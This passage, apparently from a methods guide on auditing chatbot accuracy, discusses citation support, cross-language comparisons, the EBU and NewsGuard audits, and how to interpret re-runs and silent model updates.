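To separate the effects of seeding from those of data voids, researchers would need to compare obscure topics that have planted pages with equally obscure topics that don't. Ning could do something similar by enlarging a private collection of web pages while keeping the model fixed. Auditors can't control the web, but they could ask about an obscure topic regularly and see whether the answers change when a new false page appears. This would show only the page's effect; they would need documents and witnesses to establish whether its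 publishers wanted to influence chatbots.

### Do the cited pages support the answer?

Google's AI Overviews always come with links, so auditors can check both which pages were chosen and how the summary uses them. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, collected results for 1,508 real queries about pregnancy and baby care. They compared the overviews with featured snippets, the short answers Google also shows on some results pages. The two were inconsistent with each other in 33% of the cases where both appeared on the same page.

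This comparison is useful because it needs no reference answer. If two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, so the error rates of the two features must add up to at least the share of contradictions. If all of the 33% of pairs that were inconsistent were contradictions, one feature would have to be wrong at least about a sixth of the time. But inconsistent answers don't always contradict each other, since they can give different advice for different circumstances. The researchers found medical safeguards in only 11% of the overviews and 7% of the snippets.

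#### Eleven per cent without support

Xu and colleagues, whose trending queries produced 7,583 overviews, first compared the cited pages with the ordinary search results. Almost 30% of the cited websites didn't appear on the first page of results. On a 0-to-1 scale of news-site reliability, the cited pages averaged 0.73 and the first-page links 0.61. But the first-page average includes links that few people click, and the cited pages were slightly less reliable than the top three links alone. An audit's conclusion can therefore depend on whether it counts every first-page link equally or only the top few.

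A language model then split the overviews into 98,020 claims and checked each one against the cited pages. The pages supported 89% of the claims. Another 7.0% appeared in none of the cited pages, 2.7% contradicted one of them, and the pages conflicted on 1.4%. For example, one overview stated that the Artemis II spacecraft would orbit the Moon, but its sources stated that it would loop around without entering orbit.

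The true share of unsupported claims may be lower than 11%. The researchers didn't collect social media posts and videos, so they couldn't check claims that relied on them. If these sources supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the share would fall to about 5.3%. Some correct claims about the weather also looked unsupported because the software saved the forecast hours or days after the overview, when the temperatures had changed. An auditor should save the cited pages at the same time as the answer.

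People agreed with 98 of the 100 language model verdicts they checked. However, the model had missed about a sixth of the facts when it split the overviews into claims, and nobody knows how many of those facts had support.

Xu and colleagues also found that overviews with more reliable sources were not much more likely to represent those sources correctly, so better sources alone would leave many of the unsupported claims in place.

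#### Support and truth

An unsupported claim may still be true. One overview said that tickets for the Coachella festival were available from the ticket seller AXS, which none of its sources mentioned. That may be correct, but a reader couldn't confirm it from the links. A chatbot can also report a page accurately when the page is wrong. The Hindi answer about merchant sailors would pass a test of citation support and still fail when checked against the BBC's figure. An answer that faithfully repeated a false Pravda story would pass the citation test too.

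The rates for other systems are often worse than 11%, though the studies set different standards. Suzgun and colleagues cite research in which 30 to 50% of individual statements in medical answers may have lacked adequate support. The European Broadcasting Union found substantial sourcing problems in chatbots' answers about the news, and Alyukov and colleagues report that chatbots often cite pages that contradict their own answers.

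Counting citations does little to show whether the search or the model failed. In the Stanford study, GPT-5 gave at least one link in 97.8% of its answers and Gemini 3 Pro in 84.7%, yet Gemini was almost nine points more accurate. Gemini's links were also harder to audit because its API returned redirect addresses that the researchers' software couldn't trace to the original pages. The researchers could count the citations but couldn't check the content of most of the cited pages.

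## Can accuracy be compared across languages?

Suppose an audit finds that a chatbot answers 90% of questions correctly in German but only 80% in Polish. The model may be worse at Polish, but other things change along with the language:

- The model's skill. It learned from far more text in some languages than in others, so it may recall a fact in German and miss it in Polish.
- The pages it retrieves. A Polish search brings up different pages, and some facts have no good page in Polish. Poor retrieval seems to explain much of the Hindi gap in the Stanford news audit.
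- The country it assumes. A question about "the election" in Polish suggests Poland.
- The wording. A translator can make a plain question stiff or ambiguous.
- The topic. If the two languages have different questions, one set may be harder.
- The grader. A judge who is stricter in one language can create a gap where none exists.

An accuracy gap between languages can come from the chatbot's skill, its retrieval or the country it assumes, and users get wrong answers in each case. A gap that comes from the audit's wording or grading is not evidence about the chatbot. A gap caused by differences in topic can be of either kind, because people in different countries do ask different things.

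### Translated questions or native ones?

An auditor can write one set of questions and translate it, or collect a separate set from the speakers of each language.

With a translated set, every question serves as its own control. If the chatbot gives the right date for when a treaty took effect in German and the wrong one in Polish, the difficulty of the fact can't be the reason. Translation also makes the comparison more precise. With the variances from the earlier example (*B* = 0.12 between questions and *W* = 0.09 within them) and 100 questions asked once in each language, the standard error of the gap for two unrelated sets is √(2(*B* + *W*)/100), or 6.5 points. For a translated set it is √((*D* + 2*W*)/100), where *D* is now the variance of the change in a question's chance of a right answer from one language to the other. If *D* is 0.04, the standard error is 4.7 points, and the auditor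 can detect a gap of about 9 points instead of 13.

But a translated question set usually favours the language it was first written in. A German newsroom, for example, will write questions about events that German media covered well. Translation errors are also common, as in the multiple-choice test where fractions had turned into dates. One check is to give the translated questions and the relevant documents to a native speaker who hasn't seen the original. If that person doesn't arrive at the reference answer either, the wording is probably at fault.

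Questions written originally in each language need no translation and are closer to what people ask. They can be used to compare how well a chatbot serves Polish users with Polish concerns and German users with German concerns. But because the topics differ as well as the languages, the comparison can't show that language caused a difference in accuracy.

An auditor who can afford both designs can collect native questions in each language and translate each set into the other. Here is an invented result:

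| | Asked in German | Asked in Polish |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from German users | 90% | 80% |
| Questions from Polish users | 82% | 84% |

An audit with native questions would compare 90% with 84% and report a gap of six points. One that translated the German questions into Polish would report a gap of ten points, and one that translated the Polish questions into German would find Polish two points ahead. All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. In this example, the chatbot does best when people ask about their own country in that country's language, and a single "language gap" would hide that.

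### Whose rules does the chatbot apply?

Translation can also change which answer is right. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (Wang and Suresh, 2026) tested how much the language of a prompt affects which country a model's answer is about. Its 60 short prompts covered public rules and services, such as "Legal protections against discrimination", and named no country, agency or statute. A bilingual researcher produced matching English and Chinese versions.

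Four American and three Chinese models answered each prompt under three conditions: no added instruction, an instruction to be helpful and concise, and an instruction to give only one answer. This produced 2,520 answers. One bilingual annotator, who couldn't see which model had written an answer, recorded which country's rules each answer used. A second person labelled 150 of the answers and agreed with the first on 83%.

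Pooling the seven models gives these shares:

| Added instruction | English prompt, US rules | English prompt, Chinese rules | Chinese prompt, US rules | Chinese prompt, Chinese rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 4% | 1% | 51% |
| Be helpful and concise | 25% | 1% | 1% | 45% |
| Give only one answer | 75% | 1% | 2% | 53% |

Most of the remaining answers compared several countries or kept to general principles. All seven models showed the same tendency, so it doesn't depend on where the developer is based. A Chinese speaker in Chicago who didn't name the country would almost never get American rules.

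The translated wording or hidden instructions from the companies could contribute to the difference, so Wang and Suresh don't claim that language alone causes it. They also used bare noun phrases as prompts, which few people would type, and sent them to APIs and to models on their own machines. A chatbot's website may get the user's location from the IP address or a saved memory, so the difference could be smaller there.

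For an accuracy audit, the simplest remedy is to name the country in the question. "At what age can people start voting in national elections in Austria?" has the same reference answer in every language. But real users often leave the country out, and an audit that always includes it will miss the errors this causes. Auditors would do better to ask both versions and score them separately.

The auditor also has to decide in advance how to grade an answer that covers several countries. With no added instruction, the models gave such answers to 46% of the English prompts and 12% of the Chinese ones. If these answers are marked correct whenever they contain the right figure, English gains an advantage that has little to do with knowledge. A reply that asks which country the user means should probably have a separate category, because it is more useful than a refusal but less useful than an answer.

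### Crossing language with location

Search auditors learned to vary a user's location while keeping the query the same. An audit of chatbots in several languages can go one step further and cross the two, so that every language is tested from every location. With German and Polish, Vienna and Warsaw, this takes four accounts. The questions concern public rules that differ between Austria and Poland, they don't name a country, and the right answer is the one that applies where the account is. Invented results might look like this:

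| | Account in Vienna | Account in Warsaw |
|---|---|---|
| Asked in German | 85% | 45% |
| Asked in Polish | 50% | 80% |

Averaged over the two cities, German and Polish both score 65%, so neither language is worse in itself. What hurts is a mismatch between language and place:

cost of a mismatch = ½ × [(*A*<sub>German, Vienna</sub> + *A*<sub>Polish, Warsaw</sub>) − (*A*<sub>German, Warsaw</sub> + *A*<sub>Polish, Vienna</sub>)]

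The difference here is 35 percentage points. Auditors working only from Vienna would have found 85% accuracy in German and 50% in Polish, and would have attributed the difference to the model's Polish. If they had tested each language only in its own country, they would have found 85% and 80%, and missed the lower accuracy for Polish speakers in Vienna.

Asking the same questions with the country named helps to explain the result. If the loss of accuracy from the mismatch disappears, the model can give the correct rules but had answered for the wrong country. If accuracy in Polish is still lower, the cause is more likely to be language skill or retrieval, and repeating the test with web search off can help to show which. The precautions from search audits also apply: all accounts should start at the same time, at least one should have an identical duplicate, and someone should check that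 the chatbot places each account in the right country. With 200 questions, both wordings and three runs, each account sends 1,200 prompts, which takes a full day at 150 prompts every three hours.

Two published audits compared several languages from a single location. In *AI chatbot accountability in the age of algorithmic gatekeeping*, Kuai, Brantner and colleagues (2025) asked Microsoft's Copilot about Taiwan's January 2024 presidential election. They asked in English, German, Swedish and Chinese, using both the traditional characters of Taiwan and the simplified characters of mainland China. They found significant differences between the languages in factual correctness, the sources Copilot used and how up to date its information was.

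According to notes on snurb.info from a conference talk about the project, the researchers sent all the questions from Sweden a few days before the vote. Copilot answered nearly 60% of them. It mostly deflected when asked who the best candidate was, and it deflected differently in the two forms of Chinese. Location can't explain these differences, since every question came from Sweden. But someone in Taipei may have got different answers, and Copilot has changed a great deal since then.

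In *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025) tested when a filter on top of a chatbot's model would replace an answer with a stock message, such as a suggestion to try a web search. They did not measure accuracy. They asked Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini about the 2024 European Parliament and US presidential elections in ten languages, using a Dutch IP address wherever they could. To find out which words triggered the filter, they changed one term at a time, for example "EU election" to "US election", and resent the prompt several times.

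Researchers report major inconsistencies between languages. If a filter blocks more questions in one language than in another, an auditor should compare accuracy only on questions the chatbot answered in both languages, and report the blocked questions separately.

### Twenty-two broadcasters grade the news

One of the largest audits to date, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), used translated questions. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) led the audit, in which 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages.

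The organisers began with questions that audiences had searched for, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?". They chose 30 core questions on which as many of the broadcasters as possible had published something, regardless of difficulty. Four broadcasters asked the questions in English and 18 translated them. The Finnish broadcaster Yle translated them into both Finnish and Swedish, making 23 sets of answers in total. Each prompt was entered in a new chat between 24 May and 10 June 2025.

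Journalists from each broadcaster then graded the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. They looked for editorialising, missing context, and problems with accuracy, sourcing and the separation of opinion from fact. An accuracy problem was "significant" if it could materially mislead a reader. The journalists graded 2,709 of a possible 2,760 answers to the core questions. The chatbots declined only 17 of 3,113 questions, including extra ones some broadcasters had added about local news.

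In total, 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common (31% of answers), followed by problems with accuracy (20%) and context (14%). An entirely correct answer that gave no link counted as having a significant sourcing problem, so the 45% is not an error rate.

The difference matters most for Gemini. The last column here comes from the grades for factual accuracy alone, whereas the study's overall 20% also includes misquotations:

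| Chatbot | Any significant problem | Sourcing | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |

Gemini scored by far the worst of the four chatbots on the headline measure, but the journalists found serious factual errors in fewer of its answers than in any other chatbot's.

#### The range between broadcasters

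Across the 23 sets of answers, the share with a significant problem ranged from 26% to 67%, and the share with a significant accuracy problem ranged from 8% to 40%. The results list these extremes without naming the broadcasters.

Chance explains only part of the variation. With about 118 answers in each set, the 23 results would typically range from about 13% to 27% if the true rate of accuracy problems were 20% everywhere. Something else must have differed, but the study can't show whether it was the chatbots' command of the language.

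The EBU states that the research "was not designed" to compare countries or languages. Yet the headline of its press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), ends with "regardless of language or territory". This is true in that every broadcaster found many problems, but it doesn't mean the problems were equally common everywhere.

Differences between languages may reflect how strictly the journalists graded. The 271 journalists graded only the answers that their own broadcaster had collected. This helps because local journalists know the stories and notice when a chatbot has altered a quotation in their language. But a strict newsroom will report more problems than a lenient one, even if the answers are equally good. The organisers tried to prevent this with written instructions, videos and examples. Project teams also checked every significant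 problem that the journalists reported. That check removes false alarms, but it is less likely to find serious errors that a lenient grader missed or accepted.

A future round could measure each team's strictness directly by having every team grade the same 30 English answers in addition to its own set. If one newsroom flagged 15% of the shared answers and another flagged 30%, a similar gap between the results in their own languages would not be evidence that the chatbots were less accurate in one of them.

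The existing data also allow comparisons between teams that worked in the same language. Four teams worked in English (in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States), three in German and three in French. If the results of the three teams working in German differ from one another as much as German results differ from Finnish ones, language is probably not the main cause of the differences.

#### "Use our sources"

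Each question also began with an instruction to use the broadcaster's own material, such as "Use NPR sources where possible," because the broadcasters wanted to see how chatbots treat their journalism. About 82% of the graded answers referred to the relevant broadcaster, or claimed to.

Few ordinary users ask a chatbot to use a particular broadcaster's sources, and this instruction can cause errors that they wouldn't otherwise see. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini presented a joke from one of the station's satirical programmes as serious evidence and supported it with a link to a video from a British newspaper. Without the request for Radio France sources, Gemini might not have found the joke. The EBU notes that the chatbots could use other sources without being penalised by the graders. Even so, the instruction probably makes the sourcing figure worse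 than it would be for normal questions.

Other choices may have helped the chatbots. Broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their websites lifted the blocks for the test, and the organisers picked questions that the broadcasters had covered. The organisers also had to settle the questions well in advance, so fewer were about fast-moving stories, which are difficult for chatbots.

The instruction also complicates comparisons between languages because it ties each language to one publisher. The Georgian broadcaster GPB complained that few of the chatbots consistently used its site as a main source, and that most answers relied on English-language summaries instead. This could be because the chatbots handle Georgian poorly or because search engines index GPB's site badly.

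Some differences between countries may not be errors. Radio-Canada asked ChatGPT whether Trump was starting a trade war, and it answered that he had, mainly against Canada and Mexico. Perplexity's answer to the Belgian broadcaster VRT named the European Union as the main target. The EBU presents this as a case of different "facts" for different users, but the two answers also differed in chatbot, language, country and requested source.

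#### Why the shared questions matter

The study's headline figures leave out the extra questions on local news, which was wise because problem rates varied widely between questions. Not counting sourcing problems, 9% of the answers about the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup had a significant problem, compared with 48% of those on whether Trump was starting a trade war. Two broadcasters with different mixes of easy and hard questions could therefore report very different rates even if the chatbots were equally good in both languages.

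The number of links is easier to compare, since a program can count them without any human judgment. Answers in English were significantly more likely to have at least one link.

### False claims in seven languages

NewsGuard's audits focus much more narrowly on questions about false claims already in circulation. In January 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots in seven languages. *AI's Multilingual Failure* (2025) reports failure rates of 55% in Russian, 51% in Chinese, 48% in Spanish, 43% in both German and English, 39% in Italian and 34% in French.

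The announcement opens with the claim that chatbots spread misinformation more readily in languages other than English. That holds for Russian, Chinese and Spanish, but chatbots did worse in English than in Italian and French. The average for the six other languages was 45%, only two points above English. The unrounded figures for German and English differ by a third of a point, which is one answer out of 300 if NewsGuard used its usual 30 prompts for each of ten chatbots.

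The rates also mix two kinds of result. NewsGuard's *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots Multilingual Edition* (2025) counts both repeated false claims and non-responses as failures. A chatbot that repeats a Kremlin story in Russian therefore counts the same as one that declines to discuss it in French. This rate reasonably measures how often users go without a correction, but it can't show in which language they are misled most often.

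Rankings of languages also vary from one audit to the next. In 2023, AlgorithmWatch published an audit of how Microsoft's chatbot answered questions about elections, including those in the German states of Hesse and Bavaria. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft's AI chatbot allegedly replies to elections questions with misinformation* reports that 52% of the answers in English contained neither an error nor an evasion, compared with 28% in German and 19% in French. French ranked last of three languages in that audit but first of seven in NewsGuard's test. The two audits used different chatbots, dates and questions, so their results don't contradict each other, but they make a fixed ranking of languages hard to believe in.

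#### English and Mandarin in 2026

A newer round separates language from topic more clearly. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, tested 11 chatbots on ten pro-China false claims for NewsGuard, with the same claims in both languages. Five were about Taiwan and five about the West. The main figures leave out malicious prompts and count only answers that repeated a falsehood:

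| Claims about | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 33% | 38% |
| The West | 15% | 25% |
| All ten claims | 24% | 33% |

The topic made more difference than the language. Switching from claims about the West to claims about Taiwan added 15 points on average, while switching from English to Mandarin added nine. A set of native questions might well test Taiwanese stories in Mandarin and Western ones in English. The auditors would then have found 38% in Mandarin and 15% in English, a gap more than twice the effect of language.

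Lin and Blachez attribute the gap to the dominance of Chinese state media among sources on the Mandarin web. One of their examples is a supposed petition by millions of Taiwanese to impeach their president. In English, Mistral's chatbot replied that there was no credible evidence of one. In Mandarin, it said the story was true and cited Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. The Mandarin answers also cited Chinese-language sites of Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, nine times, while the English answers never cited it.

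Training data may also contribute. Lin and Blachez cite a May 2026 Nature study of a widely used training dataset, which found that almost a quarter of the text about Chinese political leaders and institutions overlapped substantially with state-coordinated phrasing. NPR, whose own propaganda test was only in English, describes research in the same journal that found a similar pattern in other countries with little media freedom. That research measured how favourably models wrote about governments, not whether they got facts right.

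The results for single chatbots are much less certain than the average. Meta AI repeated falsehoods in 10% of its English answers and 25% of its Mandarin ones, and Lin and Blachez describe it as 2.5 times more likely to do so in Mandarin. But each chatbot's percentages come from only 20 answers per language, so Meta AI repeated falsehoods in two English answers and five Mandarin ones. Eight of the 11 chatbots did worse in Mandarin and three (ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's Pi) did worse in English. Eleven coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about 23% of the time. The method description also lists Grok-2 and Gemini 2.0, which were old versions by July 2026, so there is some doubt about which models gave the answers.

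The difference between the 51% in Chinese from January 2025 and the later 33% in Mandarin is not good evidence that chatbots have improved. The 51% includes non-responses, while the 33% excludes both non-responses and malicious prompts. The false claims tested were also different.

### The languages that auditors leave out

Audits of online platforms have covered a small part of the world's languages. In a review of 176 such audits, Urman and colleagues found that 132 examined English content, or 75.4% of those for which language mattered. German came second with 15 audits, followed by Russian with nine and French with seven. Chinese, Spanish and Italian had five each, and Arabic had three. Another 17 audits used an unspecified mix of languages. No audit focused on Hindi, which has about 609 million speakers.

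Spanish and Japanese each make up between 5% and 6% of online content, about as much as German, but Japanese appeared in only one audit, so the amount of text on the web doesn't fully explain the imbalance. The choice of countries is just as uneven, with the United States featured in 100 of the audits and India in four at most.

Urman and colleagues searched with English terms and covered papers up to the end of 2024, so they missed the Stanford test of news in Hindi, Arabic and Turkish. They suspect they also missed some studies of generative AI, because researchers in that field often don't call their work auditing. However, searches in Mandarin and five European languages yielded no further audits.

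Chatbot audits are likely to be scarcest in the languages where chatbots make the most errors. Auditors tend to work in languages for which they can find fact-checkers, reference answers and a reliable LLM judge. Chatbots depend on much the same written material as audits do, so they may also have the least material to draw on in languages where audits are hardest to set up.

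## What does a re-run months later measure?

Search auditors who want to measure change often collect results every day. *Search media and elections* collected Google results daily for six months before the 2018 US elections. It tracked which types of website came up for each candidate, how stable the results were and which party the websites leaned towards. Trends were much the same for Democrats and Republicans. Results differed more between incumbents and challengers, with incumbents' results being more moderate and mainstream, according to Stanford News (2019).

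*Novelty in news search* (2022), a study of the 2020 elections, describes the 2018 search results as relatively stable. Some shifts suggested causes inside Google, such as a monthly synchronisation of its servers. Detecting such a pattern requires frequent collection. If results for hundreds of unrelated candidates change on the same day, a change at Google is a more likely cause than hundreds of separate campaigns.

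The information behind a search result can change even when the link stays the same. Wan, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Searching for Elected Officials*, ran daily searches for members of the US House of Representatives in the last four months of 2020. Seven websites supplied 64.2% of all results, and sources such as Twitter and Wikipedia dominated. A Wikipedia article can stay at the top of the results while its editors rewrite it.

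Chatbot auditors often have only two rounds, months apart, because message limits and grading make each round expensive. Two scores can't show whether accuracy changed gradually or overnight, and at least six things may have changed in between:

- The model. A company can retrain or replace it without changing the name on the screen.
- The hidden instructions. A new system prompt or safety filter can make the same model refuse more questions or write in a different style.
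- Retrieval. The chatbot may search more often or use a different index, and the web has new pages.
- The facts. "Who is the Pope?", one of the EBU's questions, got a new right answer in May 2025. A chatbot that kept giving the old one went from right to wrong without changing.
- The grader. New staff or an updated LLM judge may be stricter.
- The company's fixes to published test questions. After NPR showed Microsoft its failed queries, for example, Bing stopped generating summaries for them.

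Using a stricter grader in the re-run changes the audit's scores but not the answers users get. Fixing a chatbot's answer to a published audit question helps only the people who ask that question.

### Three chatbots in 2023 and 2024

In *LLMs as information warriors?* (2024), Makhortykh, Baghumyan and colleagues audited three chatbots in October 2023 and again in May 2024. They manually asked each chatbot 28 questions about Kremlin disinformation, once in each language (English, Ukrainian and Russian) per round, for a total of 504 answers. In both rounds, the procedure and grading were much the same as in *Stochastic lies*. Two questions about war deaths asked for the number "until August 2023", so their right answers were the same in both rounds.

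Between the rounds, Google replaced its chatbot Bard, including the model behind it, with Gemini. Microsoft's Copilot and Perplexity changed internally but remained largely the same products. The share of right answers changed as follows:

| Chatbot | English | Ukrainian | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 61% → 96% | 64% → 89% | 4% → 82% |
| Google (Bard, then Gemini) | 64% → 75% | 96% → 61% | 56% → 25% |
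| Copilot | 46% → 64% | 64% → 54% | 46% → 57% |

With 28 questions asked once per round, the standard error of a change is about 8 points in the earlier worked example, so a change has to exceed about 16 points to rule out chance. Copilot's 11-point rise in Russian is a net gain of three questions and could easily be chance, as could its 10-point loss in Ukrainian and Google's 11-point gain in English. Perplexity's gains and Google's losses in Ukrainian and Russian are too large to attribute to chance.

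Copilot's 18-point gain in English only just passes. Even if no chatbot had changed, there would be a 37% chance that at least one of the table's nine comparisons would pass. The 8 points are also based on the assumption that two runs disagree on 18% of the questions. Copilot's answers probably varied more than that in 2023, which would raise the threshold.

*Stochastic lies* can be used to check the English results, because it put what appear to be the same 28 questions to the same chatbots four times in October 2023. Bard averaged 73% and Copilot 56%, so the single runs in the table, at 64% and 46%, were probably low by chance. Measured from those averages, Google's gain in English falls to two points and Copilot's to eight, while Perplexity's is still 32. Makhortykh and colleagues report that all three chatbots improved in English, but the evidence is strong only for Perplexity.

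#### Wrong answers and missing ones

A chatbot can become much more accurate just by starting to answer. Here are the Russian results again, with non-responses in a separate column and the last column calculated by subtraction:

| Chatbot | Round | Right | Non-response | Wrong or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 2023 | 4% | 86% | 10% |
| Perplexity | 2024 | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| Google | 2023 | 56% | 21% | 23% |
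| Google | 2024 | 25% | 29% | 46% |
| Copilot | 2023 | 46% | 18% | 36% |
| Copilot | 2024 | 57% | 18% | 25% |

In 2023, Perplexity struggled to write in Russian at all. By May 2024 it answered nearly every question, which accounted for almost all of its gain in accuracy. A Russian speaker was 20 times as likely to get a right answer as in 2023, but still had about a 10% chance of getting one that was wrong or only partly right.

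Google's decline in Russian is more worrying than its decline in Ukrainian, because non-responses rose by only eight points while wrong or partly right answers doubled. In Ukrainian, Google lost 35 points, 21 of them because non-responses rose from 0% to 21%. The other 14 came from wrong or partly right answers, which rose from 4% to 18%.

Some of Gemini's "wrong" answers were close to refusals. Bard had answered no when asked in Russian whether the Azov regiment consists only of Nazis. On questions like this, Gemini often replied that nobody could give a definitive answer, and sometimes cited the Russian view to show that the matter was uncertain. Such a reply doesn't match the reference answer, but it doesn't repeat the false claim outright. Another team might have counted it as an evasion, though the fall in right answers would be the same.

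Gemini gave no proper answer in any of the three languages when asked whether Putin is responsible for Russian war crimes, which suggests a deliberate restriction rather than missing knowledge. For the other drops in accuracy, the audit can't separate the effect of the new model from that of new instructions or filters, because Google changed the whole product. It still shows that Google's chatbot gave fewer right answers to these questions in Ukrainian and Russian than it had seven months earlier.

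Small samples can also make a change look dramatic. When Copilot mentioned the Kremlin's view in Russian, it rebutted that view 100% of the time in 2023 and 71% in 2024. But only 9% of its Russian answers mentioned the Kremlin's view in 2023, so the 100% was based on two or three answers.

### Did GPT-4 get worse in 2023?

An earlier dispute shows how a change of style can look like a loss of ability in a re-run. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through the API. GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether a number was prime fell from 84% to 51%. On 50 programming problems, the share of its programs that ran and passed the tests without edits fell from 52% to 10%.

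*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a response to an early version of the paper, argued that the model's behaviour had changed but that nothing showed a loss of ability. The June version had put formatting marks around its code, which stopped the testing site from running it. In the revised paper, Chen and colleagues removed the extra text and tested the programs again. GPT-4's success rate was now 52% in March and 70% in June, an 18-point gain instead of the original 42-point loss. They still consider the formatting a problem, because the prompt had asked for code only.

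The early version had also tested only prime numbers. The response added 500 numbers that aren't prime and found that GPT-4 had nearly always guessed "prime" in March and "not prime" in June. On a list of only primes, this change looks like a collapse in accuracy. Chen and colleagues then added 500 non-primes of their own, but still found the fall in accuracy from 84% to 51%.

The choice of numbers probably explains most of this disagreement. The critics used only non-primes without small factors, which are hard to recognise. Chen and colleagues drew from all non-primes between 1,000 and 20,000. About two-thirds of those are even or end in 5, so the March version could identify many of them from the last digit. The same two models can therefore show a large decline on one set of questions and almost none on another.

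Factual questions had the same problem. On questions that required combining facts from several Wikipedia passages, GPT-4's score rose from 1.2% to 37.8%. In one March example, GPT-4 had found the right answer, but the software around it expected a different format and returned an error. An auditor who sees such a large rise should read some of the answers before calling it a gain in knowledge.

Chen and colleagues tested models that are now long out of date, but they also ran the same version twice as a control. For GPT-3.5, 2.8% of answers to an opinion survey changed between two runs of the March version, and 7.0% changed between two runs of the June version. Between the March and June versions, 27% changed, so chance can't explain most of the difference.

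### Asking nearly every day

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models*, applied the daily schedule of search audits to language models during the 2024 US election. From 23 July to 12 November, they put more than 12,000 questions to 12 systems, most of them daily. Three of the systems were ordinary models the researchers had connected to Google Search. The researchers used APIs because message limits and personalisation ruled out the chatbots' websites. They spent more than $33,000.

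They sorted their questions by what could change the answers. Some, such as how the election process works, should have the same answer throughout the campaign. Others, such as what controversies a candidate faces, can change with the news. Another 32 came from standard benchmarks and were unrelated to the election. If a model's answers to the stable questions shift, a change to the model is a likely cause. If a system with web search changes only its answers to the news-dependent questions, the news is a better explanation.

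To compare so many answers, software turned each one into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. The researchers then calculated how far each answer was from the model's average answer to that question:

distance = 1 − (**u** · **v**) / (|**u**| |**v**|)

Here **u** stands for the day's answer and **v** for the average. The distance is 0 when the two point in the same direction and grows as their meanings diverge. It shows that an answer has changed, but not whether it has become more accurate or less.

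Answers changed suddenly on 3 September, 24 September and 2 October, and the changes lasted. The October change affected only GPT-4o and coincided with a switch from its May version to its August version. The researchers found no clear explanation for either September change.

The shift on 3 September affected several Claude and GPT models, and the researchers see it as a sign that the systems changed. A change in the researchers' own software would explain the shared date, though they don't report one for the Claude or GPT models. Two rival companies are unlikely to update their models on the same day, and the researchers had requested Claude 3.5 Sonnet by a dated version that should have stayed the same. The name of the Perplexity model they used also changed that day.

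The shifts were also small. Both before and after 3 September, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to predict how men and women would vote, with only slight changes in wording. The study's limit on answer length also created false stability. To save money, the researchers cut off every answer after 128 tokens. Some search-equipped models had only restated the question by then, so their answers looked alike from day to day.

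### NewsGuard's rates over time

NewsGuard has tested leading chatbots on false claims in the news since 2024. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares August 2024 with August 2025:

| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Non-response | 31% | 0% |
| Debunked the claim (by subtraction) | 51% | 65% |

Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that chatbots repeated nearly twice as many falsehoods as before, but also debunked more. It explains that companies had given their chatbots web access and let them answer more prompts. Among the prompts they answered, the false share rose from 26% to 35%, a much smaller increase than the headline suggests.

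Results also swing from month to month. NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reports a fail rate, which includes non-responses, of 40% for June 2025, 25% for July and 35% for August. The chatbots probably did not improve that much in July and then lose most of the gain within weeks. The claims are a more likely cause, because NewsGuard takes them from current news and usually tests only ten. If the fail rate varies between claims with a standard deviation of 20 points, choosing ten new claims gives the difference between two editions a standard error of 20 × √(2/10), or about 9 points, so a 15-point swing could occur even if the chatbots had not changed.

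Results for single chatbots are less certain still. NewsGuard first published scores for individual chatbots in September 2025, with its August results. Perplexity's rate of repeating false claims had risen from 0% to 46%, according to Euronews (2025). The Decoder reports that Perplexity had debunked every claim in 2024, so a greater willingness to answer can't explain the increase. The increase is also too large to be random variation in individual answers, but the new claims may have been harder.

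Mistral's Le Chat scored 37% in both rounds, which is weak evidence that it hadn't changed. Each round had 30 answers and used different claims, so the standard error of the difference is at least 12 points, and a real change of 20 points could have gone unnoticed.

NewsGuard now publishes the monitor quarterly. Its rate of repeated false claims for January 2026 was just over 28%, and the public page for the May 2026 edition gives no rate. A new set of claims could easily produce a fall from 35% to 28%. The 7% that Abu-Fadel reports from NPR's test in July 2026 is not comparable with these rates, because that test had no malicious prompts and counted only answers that never challenged the claim. The trend was more favourable for the BBC's ordinary news questions, where the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% between its two rounds.

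### How to detect an unannounced change

A re-run months later may test a different model, even if the model's name hasn't changed. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested how ChatGPT responds to users with delusional ideas. When they repeated the test two months later under the same API name, "gpt-5-chat-latest", the results reversed completely. OpenAI can point that name to a newer version at any time. The study was about harmful conversations, not facts, but a fact audit that used such a name would face the same problem.

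The cheapest way to detect a change in a model is to track the probabilities it gives to tokens. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) did this for 189 API services, using hourly requests for more than four months. Each request was for a single token, and the probabilities that the model gave to the candidates were recorded. A modified model can pick the same token as before but give it a slightly different probability, so this method can detect changes that don't alter the answer. It costs about 14 cents a year, compared with $332 for a method based on benchmark questions.

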